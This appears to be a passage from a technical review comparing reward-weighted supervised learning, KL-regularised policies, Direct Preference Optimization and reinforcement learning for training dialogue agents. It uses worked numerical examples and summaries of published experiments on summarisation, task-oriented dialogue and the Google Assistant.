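$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[r(x,y)\,\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

Every message from the agent gets the reward for the whole conversation as its weight. An ordinary supervised training program can do this with a small change.

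The three replies to "I didn't get the job" made up 50%, 30% and 20% of the records and had rewards of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.9. Multiplying each share by its reward gives 0.10, 0.21 and 0.18. The best policy under this formula chooses replies in proportion to these products, so it produces "I'm sorry" 20% of the time, "What happened?" 43% and the helpful reply 37%. Its average reward is 0.67, compared with 0.49 for plain imitation.

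Mukherjee and colleagues prove that this objective, plus a constant, never exceeds the policy's true expected reward, as long as no reward is negative. The two are equal for the policy that produced the data, so improving the weighted objective from that point guarantees an improvement in the expected reward. In the job example, this guarantees an average reward of at least 0.58. One round of training on fixed records looks like supervised learning, but the procedure looks like reinforcement learning when the developer repeats it many times, each time sampling new replies from the improved policy. In the example, a second round changes the shares to 6%, 45% and 49%, and further rounds approach the pure reward maximiser.

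Adding the same number to every reward changes what weighted training learns, even though it doesn't change which policy earns the most, because the order of the replies and the gaps between their rewards stay the same. If 9 is added, the weights become 9.2, 9.7 and 9.9, and the weighted formula produces shares of 48%, 31% and 21%, which is almost plain imitation. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore also tried standardised rewards, which measure how far a conversation scored above or below the average for the same question. Conversations below the average get negative weights, so training makes them less likely, but the guarantee no longer holds with these rewards.

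### The policy that a KL penalty selects

Under a KL penalty, the best policy is the reference policy reweighted by an exponential of the reward:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The number $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the job example, with $\beta = 0.5$, the exponential factors for the three replies are 1.49, 4.06 and 6.05, which change their shares from 50%, 30% and 20% to 24%, 38% and 38%.

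A developer can reach this policy without reinforcement learning. She samples replies from the imitator and keeps all of the helpful ones, 67% of the questions and 25% of the "I'm sorry" replies. These rates are the exponential factors divided by the largest factor. Of the replies she keeps, 24% are helpful, 38% are questions and 38% are "I'm sorry", so a supervised learner that imitates them learns the same policy. Because the model wrote these replies itself, imitating them also largely avoids the mismatch between what a human demonstrator knows and what the model knows.

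In both cases the reward and $\beta$ specify the goal. If the developer has scored "What happened?" too highly, both methods will produce an agent that asks it too often.

### Direct Preference Optimization

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used the formula for the best policy to remove the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning stage. Rearranged, it gives the reward that would make a given policy the best one:

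$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ is hard to calculate because it is a sum over every possible reply. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same message, so the $Z(x)$ terms cancel. This leaves a loss that depends only on the policy and the reference:

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

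Here $y_w$ is the reply the rater preferred, $y_l$ is the other one, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$.

Suppose 67% of raters prefer the helpful reply to "I'm sorry", which corresponds to a reward difference of 0.7. At the start the policy equals the reference, so the formula predicts a 50% preference. Training then makes the helpful reply more likely and "I'm sorry" less likely, until they are 1.9 and 0.47 times as likely as in the reference. Training balances there because $0.5 \times \ln(1.9/0.47) \approx 0.7$, which matches the reward difference. These are the same changes that took the helpful reply from 20% to 38% and "I'm sorry" from 50% to 24%.

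The method works on a fixed set of comparisons, and the model doesn't have to write any replies during training. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes this as alignment that resembles supervised learning. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the method as more stable and much simpler to implement. Yet developers had been pursuing the same objective with reinforcement learning, so neither "supervised learning" nor "reinforcement learning" fits the method very well.

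Rafailov and colleagues compared direct preference optimization (DPO) with reinforcement learning for summarizing Reddit posts. Both methods started from the same model, which had been trained to imitate human-written summaries. GPT-4 judged DPO's summaries better than human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 57% for reinforcement learning. When people compared the two methods' summaries directly, they preferred DPO's 58% of the time.

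Their test on dialogue is weaker evidence. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons and judged single replies. A public model trained on the same data by reinforcement learning did no better than the untrained base model, whatever settings they tried. They therefore used the best of 128 sampled replies as a rough stand-in for reinforcement learning, and their method did about as well or better. The test shows that the method works for single replies, but not that it beats a well-run reinforcement learning stage.

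### What still differs in practice

These equivalences assume that the model can represent the best policy, that training finds it, and that the data contain enough examples of every relevant reply. Real training does not fully meet any of these conditions.

The Kempner Institute's *Energy-Based Fine-Tuning* explains that supervised fine-tuning never evaluates the model on text it has generated, so this training can't correct the way the model drifts as it continues. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own text. This difference may matter less than it seems for a single reply, because a language model normally can't take back a word it has written and so has little chance to practise recovering from mistakes. In a conversation, it can apologise or correct itself on the next turn, so practice should be more useful.

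The kinds of training also differ in whether they use bad replies. A developer who imitates only the good replies discards what the raters said about the rest. In Rafailov and colleagues' summarisation test, imitating only the preferred summaries hardly improved on the starting model, whereas training on both the preferred and rejected summaries did improve on it. A cruder method that made rejected replies less likely, without the researchers' weighting for how badly the model had ordered each pair, could make the model's text degenerate.

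Exploration is harder to classify. Very rare replies are as hard to find with reinforcement learning as by filtering samples, but reinforcement learning keeps sampling from the improved policy, so rare replies can gradually become common. Li, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Investigation of Language Understanding Impact for Reinforcement Learning Based Dialogue Systems*, made a similar argument for simulated users, which let an agent try situations that the recorded conversations don't cover. Their agent booked the right film tickets in 91% of simulated conversations, compared with 41% for an agent with hand-written rules. They didn't test an agent trained by imitation, so the result doesn't show how much exploration helped.

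Training an agent for effects over many turns doesn't strictly require reinforcement learning. A developer could use CollabLLM's scores for possible continuations to choose which replies the agent should imitate. But copying whole successful conversations limits the agent to sequences of replies that somebody has already used, whereas Hong and colleagues' agent could combine parts of different conversations.

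Most of these differences depend on where the training replies come from and whether the developer collects new ones as the model improves. Supervised learning on fresh, scored samples has many of the advantages of reinforcement learning, and reinforcement learning on fixed records lacks some of them.

### When judging is easier than producing

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) asked why reinforcement learning should help when the same human comparisons could train the policy directly. A reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons it learned from. The policy's new replies don't add any human judgements either, because the reward model scores them. Swamy and colleagues prove that training directly on the comparisons and training through a reward model produce the same policy if the reward model and the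 policy can represent equivalent sets of functions and training finds the best of each.

They then tested this on summaries of Reddit posts, and offline and online training gave different results. Both versions used Direct Preference Optimization, with the same starting model, human comparisons, settings and number of training steps. The offline version trained on the human comparisons. For the online version, the model wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model trained on those same comparisons ranked them, and the top and bottom summaries became a new training pair. GPT-4o judged the online version's summaries better. A round of online training also improved a model that had already been trained offline, without any new human judgements.

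Swamy and colleagues considered several possible explanations for the online gain. One was that additional samples make the best policy easier to find, but nearly tripling the number of posts used for online training hardly helped. Another was that reward models benefit more than policies from varied data, but the gain remained when all the comparisons came from a single model.

They favour the explanation that judging can be simpler than producing. To judge a route through a maze, for example, you need to check only that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but to produce one you need to know which way to turn at every junction. If a simple judge is enough, a reward model can learn it from relatively few comparisons. Reinforcement learning then has to consider only policies that are best according to some simple judge, a much smaller set than all possible policies. Direct training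 searches the larger set with the same amount of data.

Their summarisation measurements fit this explanation. Reward models much smaller than the policy picked the best summary nearly as well as those the same size as the policy, and larger ones did no better. Reward models that scored a whole summary also predicted held-out human choices more accurately than those that computed the score from the probability of each token, as a policy does. Swamy and colleagues say this explanation has the least evidence against it, but accept that other factors may contribute.

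It seems plausible that judging a reply is easier than writing one in some parts of conversation. Most people can tell that a lecture is a poor answer to "I didn't get the job" more easily than they can write a good answer. But if the goal is for the user to be better off in a month, the judge has to predict how she will react and what she will do next. A good adviser needs similar knowledge, so judging may be hardly any easier than writing, and the advantage could shrink or disappear.

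### Direct comparisons on dialogue

Li, Kiseleva and de Rijke (2020) questioned whether reinforcement learning deserved its popularity in task-oriented dialogue. Their paper, *Rethinking Supervised Learning and Reinforcement Learning in Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems*, compares agents that help tourists with hotels, restaurants, trains and other services. The agents chose from 166 basic actions, such as giving a hotel's address, and learned from about 10,000 human conversations. The reinforcement learning agents began with imitation and then practised with a simulated user. The researchers tested every agent with that same simulated user.

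| Training | Network | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Standard | 57.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, hand-written reward | Standard | 57.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, reward learned from human conversations | Standard | 81.7% |
| Imitation | Chooses actions in sequence | 81.6% |
| Imitation | Separate layer for each action | 86.3% |
| Adversarial training without reinforcement learning | Separate layer for each action | 87.4% |

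The first three rows use the same network. Reinforcement learning with the hand-written reward added almost nothing to imitation, while a better reward added 24 points. The last three rows match or beat that result without a simulated user in training, but they also change the network. They therefore show that improving the network can help as much as improving the reward, but not that imitation is the better method.

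The learned reward also needed a lot of data. With a tenth of the human conversations, reinforcement learning lowered its agent's success rate from 31.7% to 21.2%, while the agent trained by imitation to choose actions in sequence still reached 70.4%.

People's preferences didn't match the ranking by success rate. Crowdworkers compared pairs of conversations for 100 tourist goals. They preferred the imitator that chose actions in sequence to the best reinforcement learning agent by 50 to 44, with 6 ties. But they preferred that reinforcement learning agent to the two agents with the highest success rates, by 50 to 42 and 51 to 39. Li and colleagues explain that those two agents added information nobody had asked for, which the success rate didn't penalise.

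The largest live comparison took place in the Google Assistant. Cohen, Ryu and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Planning in Open-Ended Dialogue using Reinforcement Learning*, studied conversations about animals in December 2021 and January 2022. Several programs proposed facts, sounds, quizzes and questions, and a dialogue manager chose among them. Randomly chosen users got either a manager trained by supervised learning or one of eight versions trained by reinforcement learning.

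Both kinds of manager learned from the same pool of about 20,000 conversations, in which a dozen evaluators had rated possible utterances from −3 to 7. The supervised manager predicted the rating of the next utterance. The reinforcement learning managers predicted that rating plus the discounted ratings of later utterances. The table compares three of them with the supervised manager. The last row gives the average rating from paid evaluators in an earlier test, where the supervised manager scored 5.67.

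| Measure | Recurrent network | Transformer | Transformer, trained as one system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation length | +30% | +23% | −0.7% |
| Cooperative answers to questions | +8% | −6.8% | −8% |
| Uncooperative answers to questions | +112% | +178% | +41% |
| Explicit positive feedback | +32% | +9.7% | −6% |
| Explicit negative feedback | −18% | +8.6% | +27% |
| Evaluators' rating | 5.17 | 5.71 | 6.53 |

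The version in the first column did best with users, and Google adopted it. It ended 20% more of its turns with a question, offered more varied content and favoured facts over animal sounds, which tend not to prompt further conversation. When a user turned down one animal, it might ask which one she wanted to hear about next. Users refused its suggestions more than twice as often, but they thanked it more and complained less.

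This is good evidence that looking ahead can help in a real product. It is less clear evidence about the kind of training, because the two kinds of manager had different goals, and the supervised one was not trained to predict later ratings. The weight given to later ratings may have mattered a great deal. The version in the first column used a discount factor of 0.95, so a rating ten steps later kept 60% of its weight. The version in the last column used 0.8, which leaves 11%, and it behaved much like the supervised manager.

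The supervised manager also learned from more ratings than the reinforcement learning versions did, 1.5 million against 150,000, and its ratings included those of utterances the system hadn't used. It was also a transformer, a newer kind of network, so the second column is the closer comparison. The version in that column had longer conversations, but it drew more complaints as well as more thanks. Cohen and colleagues give no margins of error for the live results. Conversation length is also a doubtful measure here, because the system itself ended a conversation when its score for the next utterance was too low.

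The evaluators gave their highest rating to the version that did worst with users, and their lowest to the one that did best. Cohen and colleagues suspect that evaluators give more weight to the immediate quality of each reply. If so, a developer who relied on the paid ratings would have released the wrong version.

Jaques and colleagues had also trained on stored conversations, and people rated their bots below the imitators the bots started from. The outcomes probably differed partly because Google's dialogue managers picked from ready-made utterances, so a mistake in the estimated reward could lead to a poor choice of topic but couldn't produce a garbled sentence.

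Mukherjee and colleagues kept the data more strictly constant by using the same conversations for every training method. To generate them, they had an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model answer questions from six collections, on subjects such as science, databases and school mathematics, in three-turn conversations. They sampled three conversations per question, and GPT-4o scored each one. The table gives the average share of correct final answers, weighting the six collections equally.

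| Use of the sampled conversations | With written reasoning | Without |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 28.6% | 34.6% |
| Direct Preference Optimization on each step | 56.3% | 48.6% |
| Imitate the highest-scoring conversations | 57.3% | 64.1% |
| Weight conversations by reward | 63.4% | 64.2% |
| Weight by standardised reward | 65.9% | 66.2% |

When the model answered without written reasoning, weighting by reward did no better than imitating the best conversations, and standardising the rewards added only about two points. Weighting had a larger advantage when the model wrote out its reasoning. The standard errors on individual collections are mostly between two and four points, so the small differences are weak evidence that one method is better.

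The untrained model got 27.7% of MMLU's four-option questions right when it wrote out its reasoning, barely above the 25% expected from random guessing. Some of the surprisingly large improvement over it may therefore come from learning to state a clear final answer. On the database questions, training with standardised rewards raised accuracy from 20% to 65%, but the overall score GPT-4o gave the conversations, which training was supposed to raise, fell from 5.65 to 4.87 out of 10.

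The simulated user also followed a fixed script, even though the paper is about learning to ask clarifying questions. It asked the question, encouraged the model to think harder and then requested a final answer. All the methods learned from conversations that the untrained model had produced. Mukherjee and colleagues didn't test a version that sampled new conversations as it improved, which was the only difference between the two kinds of training in Swamy and colleagues' experiment.
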